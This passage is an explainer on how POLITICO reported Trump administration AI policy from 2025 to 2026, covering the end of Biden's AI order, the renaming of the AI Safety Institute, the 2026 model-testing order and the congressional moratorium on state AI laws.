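# POLITICO's coverage of Trump administration AI policy and the fight over state AI laws

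## What is POLITICO's AI policy reporting, and what did it have to cover in January 2025?

POLITICO is a news organisation based in Arlington, Virginia, that covers politics and government policy in the United States and Europe. Two former Washington Post journalists, John Harris and Jim VandeHei, launched it in January 2007 with money from the banker and media executive Robert Allbritton, and the German publisher Axel Springer bought it in 2021 for more than $1 billion. Its reporting on artificial intelligence mostly covers executive orders, bills in Congress, state laws, and the companies and campaigners who try to shape them. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. From then on, POLITICO's technology reporters had to follow which federal efforts to address AI's risks would end, and whether the federal government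 would also try to stop the states from acting.

POLITICO's website is free and serves anyone who follows politics. POLITICO Pro, which started in 2011, is a subscription service for people who work on policy for a living. Pro says it has more than 300 journalists and 22 coverage areas, and it sells tools for tracking bills and regulations alongside the news. Its reporters form a dedicated team inside the POLITICO newsroom, according to its FAQ. When Pro still covered 16 areas, Digiday reported that 20,000 of POLITICO's 30 million monthly visitors were Pro readers and that a five-person subscription cost $8,000. By 2023 Pro was bringing in over $100 million a year, more than half of the company's revenue, according to Vanity Fair figures cited in a February 2025 NPR story on The Public's Radio.

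Pro subscribers get Morning Tech, a newsletter of short items on what Congress, agencies and lobbying groups are doing that day. Digital Future Daily, another POLITICO newsletter, has a broader scope, which its tagline describes as how "the next wave of technology is upending the global economy". *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now* (Robertson, 2024), a typical issue, starts from an interview in which Trump, then a candidate, told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI "is a superpower" and also "very disconcerting". At the AI & Tech Summit, a live event, POLITICO staff question officials, legislators and executives before an invited audience and on a livestream.

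### The reporters and their methods

A few reporters' bylines recur in the coverage. Mohar Chatterjee joined the staff to cover technology and AI after a year as a fellow, and has master's degrees in journalism and computer science, according to Talking Biz News. Brendan Bordelon covers technology, mostly in Congress and the White House. Gabby Miller writes Morning Tech, Derek Robertson wrote Digital Future Daily, and Christine Mui has co-written several of the AI stories with Bordelon. Steve Heuser edits them. His speaker's biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Steve Heuser*, lists him as global technology editor, in charge of building up tech policy coverage on both sides of the Atlantic.

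*For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025), the Morning Tech issue of 20 November 2025, is a good example of how POLITICO's reporters work. Bordelon and Mui had obtained draft documents for an executive order against state AI laws. The newsletter summarised the draft agency by agency, then gave the response of an unnamed White House official, who called all such talk speculation until an order was "officially announced". Congress was considering a similar measure, and the newsletter's account of it relied on a person close to the House Republican leadership, whom POLITICO granted anonymity to describe private deliberations. A second unnamed person, familiar with the negotiations, found it "hard to see this coming together".

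A leaked draft is strong evidence of what officials had on paper on a particular day, but much weaker evidence of what they will do. Miller's newsletter said the order could come "as soon as Friday", meaning 21 November, but Trump did not sign one until 11 December. Unnamed sources are hard to assess because their motives are unclear. Someone near the leadership who tells a reporter that the votes are missing may be describing the situation or hoping to make it true, and readers can't tell which.

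The reporters also do many on-the-record interviews, which are easier to check. At the September 2025 summit, Bordelon questioned Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and his colleague Rachael Bade questioned Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

Much of the reporting is behind Pro's paywall, so non-subscribers often learn of it second-hand, from people with a stake in the story. Anyone can read the November newsletter in full because Demand Progress, an advocacy group, posted a copy. That newsletter reported on a letter against overriding state AI laws from more than 250 groups, including Demand Progress.

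### Who pays for it

Pro's customers include people whose job is to influence the policies it covers. Its main sales page addresses lobbyists, executives, consultants and analysts, and offers to help them "navigate and influence the business of government". About a year after the launch, a Pro executive told Nieman Lab that roughly a third of subscribers worked in government, another third in trade associations, think tanks and similar organizations, and the rest elsewhere. By 2025 the company was saying that most worked in the private sector. None of these figures shows how many work for AI developers. Pro can also sell coverage of the fight over state laws. POLITICO Pro's *AI laws surge in states as Trump signs executive order* offers readers who fill in a form a data-backed analysis of the dispute, including how "regulatory uncertainty" could affect business decisions.

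Sponsors are easier to identify. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, sponsored the November 2025 Morning Tech through a campaign called Don't Break What Works. Its advertisement urged Congress to reject a bill on app stores, so it was lobbying placed where legislators' staff would see it. A group called Spectrum for the Future sponsored the Digital Future Daily issue containing *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC* (Robertson, 2023), which reported on POLITICO's own summit that year.

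In the agenda for the 2025 summit (POLITICO, 2025), journalists interview the public officials, while POLITICO's chief commercial officer, Cally Baute, hosts "Executive Insights" sessions with Salesforce, a software company, and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. An Adobe executive also gives a talk, with no interviewer listed. This division suggests that POLITICO tries to keep its reporters out of the business sessions. People who came to hear about AI regulation still heard from regulators and from companies with an interest in regulation on the same morning.

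Axel Springer, which owns POLITICO (Fortune, 2023), made an agreement in December 2023 with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) described it as the first of its kind with a publishing house. ChatGPT would answer some questions with summaries of Axel Springer articles, including paywalled ones, and link to the originals, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI would also pay to train its models on the publisher's content, but the companies did not disclose how much.

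Two other facts about the owner are relevant to POLITICO's AI coverage. When Axel Springer bought POLITICO, Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said that staff would have to adhere to the company's principles, which include support for a free-market economy. In 2025, however, the journalists' union took POLITICO's management to arbitration over the publication's own AI products and won.

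The federal government is both a POLITICO customer and a subject of its reporting. In early February 2025, a payroll fault at POLITICO set off a false story on social media that the company depended on grants from USAID, the foreign aid agency. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, took up the claim and announced that more than $8 million in subscriptions would end. That was roughly what all federal agencies together had spent on Pro in a year, which CNN put at $8.2 million using public spending records. USAID's share was $44,000 over two fiscal years, according to Dyos (2025), in *News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos*. Dyos also quoted a senior POLITICO executive who gave a higher total of over $16 million for Pro and other products. Thirty-eight House Republicans were also customers, spending more than $300,000 between them in the first nine months of 2024.

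At least some agencies went ahead with the cancellations. The Agriculture Department told NPR that it had ended its POLITICO subscriptions on 5 February, and Poynter's *News Suppression*, a running log of government actions against the press, records a State Department memo that put POLITICO on a list of contracts to end first. The $8.2 million is about 8 percent at most of Pro's revenue of over $100 million, so the loss would be noticeable but the company could survive it.

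Relations worsened on 18 September 2026, when Trump announced that he was barring POLITICO, CNN and MS NOW from the White House (Pantazi, 2026, *Trump bans CNN, MS NOW and Politico from White House*). The three sued, so POLITICO has been covering an administration that it is also fighting in court. On 13 October Timothy Kelly, a federal judge whom Trump had appointed, blocked the ban until trial. He found that it was probably unlawful retaliation for coverage the president disliked, but added that nobody should read the ruling as calling Trump's concerns about accuracy "unfounded" (NPR, 2026, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now*). The administration appealed the next day (Katz, 2026, *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House*).

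This list doesn't establish a slant, because the interests on it could influence coverage in different ways. Industry money might encourage one treatment of AI regulation, and a quarrel with the White House might encourage another. The November newsletter carried a tech lobby's advertisement, but it also gave its "first in" label, which marks an exclusive, to the letter from groups opposing what several tech executives wanted. One issue proves little, and a better test is to compare particular stories with the documents they describe.

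### The law in January 2025

Federal AI policy then rested largely on an executive order, which is a written instruction from the president to executive branch departments and agencies. An order has legal force only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president the relevant power. A president can use one to tell agencies what to study, what to buy, or how to use the authority they have, but not to create a new crime, spend money that Congress has not approved, or strike down a state law. The next president can cancel it by signing another.

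Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, applied mostly to the government. It directed agencies to write guidelines and rules, appoint AI officers and in some cases propose regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Private companies mainly faced a narrower duty to report. Developers of the most powerful systems had to give the government their safety test results and other critical information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). No company needed a licence or a passing test result before releasing a model. The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president demand information from industry.

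Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. By then, according to the Biden administration, agencies had met nearly all of the order's deadlines. Some of what they produced could outlast the order. For instance, the White House budget office had issued two memos in 2024 on how agencies should use and buy AI, and Wiley's lawyers told clients to watch whether the new administration would revoke or rewrite them.

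The order also led to the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that was supposed to work out how to test advanced AI systems and publish guidelines and best practices. These were voluntary, so the institute's work depended on AI companies' cooperation. Congress had never written the institute into law, which left its mandate up to whoever ran the executive branch.

Congress had passed no general law on AI, and state legislators were hearing about deepfakes and automated hiring from their voters. They introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Republican-led states took part too, including Utah, which passed a law in March 2024 on when businesses must disclose that they are using AI. Most of the bills that succeeded were narrow, and more than half the states passed laws on deepfakes.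 Broad bills had a harder time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on safety requirements for the most advanced models but signed 18 laws on specific uses in the same year.

Colorado went furthest with its AI Act, which was signed in May 2024 and was then due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The act covers "high-risk" systems, which make, or are "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. For example, if an employer in Denver uses software to score job applications and interviews only the top tenth, the score is a substantial factor in who gets hired. The system therefore counts as high-risk, and the law places duties on both the company that built it and the employer. A main aim of the law is to prevent discrimination on grounds such as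 race or sex.

The software company probably sells the same product in Texas and New York. If each state defines high risk differently, the company has to work out which rules apply where, and this is the "patchwork" that industry groups complain about. Their preferred remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can say in a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or courts can infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once. Congress can also set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. Brookings, which opposed a blanket override, argued that states can usually add protections beyond a federal minimum, and that barring them from doing so with no federal standard in place would halt oversight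 of privacy and civil rights.

A state law can be preempted only by a federal law or by a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. Trump could therefore revoke Biden's executive order with a signature, but he could not override Colorado's AI law that way.

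## How did POLITICO report the end of Biden's AI order and the turn away from "AI safety"?

Trump ended Biden's AI order in two steps, three days apart, though later accounts sometimes treat them as one. On 20 January 2025 he signed an order that cancelled more than 70 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In its opening section, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's AI order takes up one line far down the list, between orders on COVID-19 vaccination and the West Bank.

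That line ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful systems give the government their safety-test results. Bloomberg Government reported the same evening that the change took effect immediately. The rest of the order mattered less by then, because agencies had already done most of what it required. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, concluded that the repeal by itself "had little substantive impact".

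In his order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump assigned three White House officials to review everything agencies had done because of Biden's order. One was the venture capitalist David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto. As far as the law allowed, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the reviewers found to be an obstacle to America's "global AI dominance". The White House budget office had 60 days to revise its two AI memos, and the reviewers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

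Trump states in the purpose section that this second order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the sections that follow only set up the review. The technology newsletter Platformer later credited the second order with ending safety-testing requirements in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, but the first order had already removed them.

Neither order mentioned the AI Safety Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations noticed the gap and argued that the institute needed strengthening.

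### From "safety" to "security"

The administration's change of vocabulary became public on 11 February, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (Fortune, 2025). His most repeated line was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

POLITICO's Digital Future Daily covered Vance's speech from Paris and contrasted the summit with earlier ones, at Bletchley Park in England and then online from Seoul, which had concentrated on safety and fairness. The newsletter wrote that Paris "arguably marked a new era of global competition". Vance wanted international rules that would help AI grow, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's main declaration.

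The newsletter also covered parts of the speech that didn't fit the headline. Vance promised to keep small developers on a level footing with large ones and to give workers a say in AI policy. Chloe Autio, a consultant who attended, found him "a lot more balanced than what some people were expecting". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology and sat on the summit's steering committee, was less impressed, calling it "stunning" that it was left to the Chinese delegation to make the case for safe and reliable AI.

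POLITICO's European reporters found that the leaders of India, France and the European Commission, and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, were already more worried about losing the AI race than about human extinction. American pressure therefore may not fully explain the turn away from AI safety.

Three days after the speech, Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute's work would stay the same. POLITICO found several wording changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, which didn't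 list the changes.

Checking the website against the official assurance was sensible, because press offices rarely announce deletions. The similarity to Vance's themes is weaker evidence that Britain was following him, because three days is a short time to decide to rename a government body and, by POLITICO's own account, Kyle was already thinking along similar lines when he came to Paris.

The US institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit. The following week, Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. Most of the staff were probationary because the institute was so new, so Axios couldn't tell whether officials objected to its work or had picked the people who were easiest to dismiss. Some members of Congress also wanted to drop "safety" from the institute's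 name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, planned to reintroduce a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and lawmakers from both parties had backed renaming it before.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In a statement quoted by Platformer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards had been voluntary from the start, and it had no power to impose limits on companies.

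### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025, almost exactly on the 180-day deadline. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. The third is mostly about spreading American technology abroad and countering China's. The plan's first section, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", has agencies look for existing rules to withdraw. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called this section the plan's biggest gift to the technology industry, but said it had few specifics.

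The orders Trump signed the same day carry more legal weight than the plan, which is a list of recommendations. One speeds up permits for AI infrastructure, and another promotes exports of American AI hardware and software. A third bars federal agencies from buying what the administration calls "woke" AI, which Trump described as technology "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas". The ban covers only federal purchases, but developers usually sell much the same model to all their customers, so a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to change what it sells to everyone else too. The rule also requires someone in government to judge which answers count as ideological.

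The plan takes a similar approach to the states, using money because the White House had no power to command them. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws. The plan recommends keeping federal AI funds away from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations*, 2025). It also says agencies should "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions", according to the passage Fortune (2025) printed on launch day. Neither sentence defines "burdensome", so a state legislator couldn't tell from them whether a bill on hiring software would cost the state a research grant.

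Mohar Chatterjee's POLITICO story on the AI Action Plan launch opened with Trump telling the audience that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from, because it was "not doable" and China wasn't doing it. Chatterjee then pointed out that the 28-page plan "did not wade into copyright" and that officials had told reporters to leave the question to the courts. She called the president's comments "a riff". The blogger Currier (2025) reproduced a long extract from the story under POLITICO's own headline, *Trump derides copyright and state rules in AI Action Plan launch*.

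The trade magazine Publishers Weekly lost that distinction in its headline, *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (Publishers Weekly, 2025), which presented a remark made on stage as a provision of the plan, although the article cites POLITICO for the officials' clarification. The magazine also interpreted Trump's call for a single federal standard as being about copyright. In Chatterjee's story, a similar line comes straight after Trump's complaint about "one state holding you up". Her version makes more sense, since copyright is already a matter of federal law.

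Others agreed with her that the plan left out copyright. The advocacy group Public Knowledge regretted the omission in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*. The music-industry site Complete Music Update, in *Getting AI companies to agree to licensing deals with copyright owners* (2025), suggested that officials may have left it out because they expected to win in court anyway. The first two rulings on generative AI, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, had found that training on copyrighted work was fair use, though both judges left openings for copyright owners. If that guess is right, the speech and the plan differed more in wording than in aims.

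The administration's language about safety also doesn't match what it kept. Public Knowledge thought the plan was "starkly divided between political posturing and serious science", and the parts it listed as serious would have suited the old AI Safety Institute. The plan supports better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it fails, and research on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) and control (keeping a model within limits that people set). It also calls for the United States to lead in evaluating AI's risks to national security.

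Much of the technical work continued under other names. The substantive loss was the reporting requirement, which ended on 20 January with no mandatory replacement. After that, the federal government relied on developers to volunteer the safety test results for their most powerful models.

### Back to testing in 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software flaws and could work out how to exploit them. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave about 50 companies access. When it wanted to expand the group to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model and noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable but hadn't received the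 same scrutiny.

Officials then began to discuss a general system. On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the next day Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said future models should go through a process and be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison implied that the government could refuse approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

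Early on 21 May, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) described a draft of the compromise, citing five unnamed people. Under the draft, developers would voluntarily submit certain models for review by several agencies, as early as 90 days before making them public. Trump called off the signing that Thursday, when executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

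As with the leaked draft of November 2025, POLITICO had good information about the document, but the date it reported didn't hold. It had qualified that date with "could".

POLITICO also gave the most specific account of why Trump changed his mind. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn credited those details to POLITICO, so his article is not a second source for them. He also cited press accounts of calls to Trump from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models.

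Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. POLITICO reported that a small White House meeting on the order's next steps took place the day before, and The Washington Times (2026) repeated the report. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted POLITICO calling the result "the AI industry's latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight". Semafor and SiliconANGLE, in *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), both presented the main change as cutting the review period from 90 days to 30.

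The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. As POLITICO described the draft, its 90 days ran up to public release. The 30 days in the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), run up to release to "other trusted partners", which can come much earlier. Anthropic's partners, for example, had Mythos in April, and it still wasn't public in June. Under the signed order's timetable, the government could have had Mythos a month before those partners and more than two months before the public.

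"The AI industry" is also too broad a name for the winners, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. The victory belonged mainly to Sacks and the executives who lobbied with him, and it was incomplete, since Trump did sign an order on testing. Outside specialists still agreed with POLITICO that the order was mild. In Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Frazier and a co-author called its vetting section "conspicuously hands-off", and the think tank CSIS took a similar view in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

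One clause bars using the section on model testing to create any mandatory licence or pre-release approval. The clause may predate Sacks's objection, though it looks like a response to it. The Washington Times found that the signed version added only a provision on hiring cybersecurity specialists. If that is right, the clause was already in the draft when Sacks complained, and his real worry must have been that a later president would remove it.

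Trump's order resembles Biden's system less than Platformer suggested in May, when it argued that companies were heading back to something very similar. (Platformer's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Biden required developers to report test results, while Trump's order lets officials run their own tests on a model, but only if the company agrees to hand it over. Trump's order is also narrower. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, so it would exclude a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

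The administration completed the testing framework in August but kept it private, although the June order required only the benchmarking process to be classified. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared that officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

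That month Trump dismissed warnings of human extinction from AI as a "hoax" while his officials disagreed over whether to restrain the technology, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

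Yet on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The commitments are voluntary, like the June order. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Trump's new "super intelligence" task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. White House officials recently asked its staff to report informally to one of their offices, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department, according to an Associated Press investigation that PBS News published as *AP sources* (2026). ABC News's version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

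## How did a ban on state AI laws get into the budget bill, and why did it lose 99–1?

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill that carried much of Trump's programme. Trump could not have imposed such a ban by executive order. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the right-leaning R Street Institute, had suggested the idea in a 2024 paper. He drew on a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

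The ban, usually called the moratorium, went through six versions in seven weeks.

| Version | Length | Penalty for a state that enforced its AI laws | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | 10 years | None in money; a flat ban | Laws that help companies deploy AI; general laws that treat AI like comparable technology |
| House, as passed 22 May | 10 years | The same | The same, plus laws with criminal penalties |
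| Senate, 5 June | 10 years | Loss of federal broadband money | Close to the House version |
| Senate, 25 June | 10 years, now a "temporary pause" | Loss of a share of a new $500 million, or of all $42 billion (disputed) | Technology-neutral laws, such as consumer protection |
| Senate, 27 June | 10 years | Loss of a share of the $500 million, with a wider risk for states that took it | The same |
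| Blackburn–Cruz deal, 29 June | 5 years | The same | Adds child safety and artists' likenesses, with a condition |

### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text late on a Sunday and took it up two days later, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The committee's *Committee Print* (2025) opens the section by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems. The ban comes two subsections later. It covers AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", which include any statistical model whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision.

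The Denver employer's hiring software would fit that definition, so Colorado could not have enforced its AI Act against the employer. The state could still have enforced an ordinary discrimination law if it applied in the same way to hiring software without AI.

The House passed the budget bill by 215–214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

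Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's House backers, later played down its purpose. In February 2026 he called it "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to leave the committee, and said it "was never intended to be a long-term solution" (Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026)). He said it aimed to make the federal government "go first" and define what states could regulate. The committee text doesn't support that account very well, because it has no clause ending the ban early if Congress passes a federal law. It is easier to believe that he didn't expect the amendment to leave the committee, since the House version was always likely to run into trouble with the Senate's rules.

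### Why Cruz tied the ban to broadband

Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Budget bills can pass by simple majority through reconciliation, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, supported the ban but identified those two tests as its weak points. Supporters could point to the $500 million for computers or argue that a single national market would raise tax revenue, but the ban itself would work just as well without the money.

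Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal funds. He chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which had $42.45 billion to help states extend high-speed internet. His 5 June version would have added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible, Roll Call (2025) reported. It would also have let the Commerce Department take back broadband money it had already committed to states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).

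The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, cleared a revised version around 21 June. Cruz published the new text on 25 June and said that only states choosing to take some of the new $500 million would have to pause their laws. Opponents read the text more broadly. The liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), pointed out that the condition applied to money made available under "this section", meaning the statute behind the entire BEAD program. The center also noted that states still had to pass the money on to internet providers, and the draft barred noncompliant states from doing so.

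On 26 June POLITICO reported that the parliamentarian had asked Cruz to make clear that the provision wouldn't affect the $42 billion. The item appeared in its live coverage of the budget bill, *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans*. It relied on Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and a leading opponent of the ban, who told POLITICO, "Yeah, that's what's going on." The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’* printed a longer version of her answer, which included the words "I don't know what they said". POLITICO made her sound more certain than she was by leaving those words out.

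The story was still accurate, since senators told Axios much the same thing that day. On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay if its conditions applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

According to POLITICO, Cruz's office said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that only the $500 million was at stake, and it refused to discuss private talks with the parliamentarian. But POLITICO noted that Cruz's own talking points referred to states "collecting new BEAD money", which could mean either amount. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, told the reporters he needed clarity on this before he could support the provision.

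### What Tennessee could have lost

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs the BEAD program, allocated $813.3 million to Tennessee, according to its announcement *Biden-Harris Administration Announces $813.3 Million to Tennessee for High-Speed Internet Infrastructure*. That is about 1.9 percent of the total, so Tennessee would have received about $9.6 million if NTIA had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions.

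The agency counted 186,394 homes and small businesses in Tennessee without high-speed internet. Giving up the new money would have cost the state about $51 for each of them, while losing the full allocation would have cost about $4,360. A legislature might well accept the smaller loss to keep an AI law it cared about, but hardly any would accept the larger one.

Tennessee did have such a law, the ELVIS Act of 2024. It protects people's voices against unauthorised copying, including AI simulations, and Nashville's music industry had championed it. Texas, Cruz's home state, had even more at stake, with $3.3 billion in BEAD money and, by the same calculation, about $39 million of the new fund. Its governor had just signed a broad AI law that, according to The Texas Tribune, would probably put the new money at risk.

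The 27 June rewrite fixed nearly all the problems that the Center for American Progress had found, but it did not entirely protect states' existing BEAD money. Cruz's office said a state could lose that money only if it took some of the new fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). By that account, Tennessee could refuse $9.6 million from the new fund and keep enforcing the ELVIS Act, but if it accepted the money and then enforced the act, it would put its existing $813 million at risk. Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to accept the new money.

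Lutnick made her argument more plausible by writing on social media that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". A voluntary fund worth $9.6 million to Tennessee could hardly do that, because states with AI laws could turn it down. Either Lutnick was exaggerating or he expected to have more leverage than Cruz admitted.

### The arguments and the lobbying

Supporters wanted one national market. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, most of them by state legislators. Supporters warned that separate reporting and audit rules in New York and Illinois alone would burden small developers. They also cited precedents such as the 1978 airline law that stopped states from regulating fares and routes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May that complying with 50 sets of rules was "very difficult to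 imagine". Others said that the resulting delay would help China.

Opponents replied that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames an AI chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that it would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Musicians worried about voice cloning. Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to the federal government taking over the states' role. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many industries already cope with different state and local rules.

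Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, partly agreed with Lucero's point. He told IAPP that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "not ideal" but had become "manageable" because the laws share concepts. He doubted that AI laws would converge in the same way.

Much of the disagreement was over whether Congress would use the ten years to write its own rules. Supporters could cite a law against non-consensual nude images, including AI-generated ones, that Cruz had just steered through Congress. But the law was narrow, and Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposed the moratorium, said he might support a version that came with a federal framework.

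The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. The National Venture Capital Association and three technology trade groups also supported it, POLITICO reported on 26 June. Quartz later reported that technology and AI companies had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, but that figure covers every issue they lobbied on.

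The following year, POLITICO's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described the industry's push for friendly federal legislation as "foundering in Washington". OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had turned to persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that would advance the company's plan for a national framework. So at least one large developer could accept state laws if it helped write them.

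Opposition to the ban extended beyond the usual consumer groups to 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, also signed a letter against the ban.

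### The deal and the last night

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been the ban's loudest critic in her party. On Sunday 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years. The deal exempted laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's names, images, voices and likenesses, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

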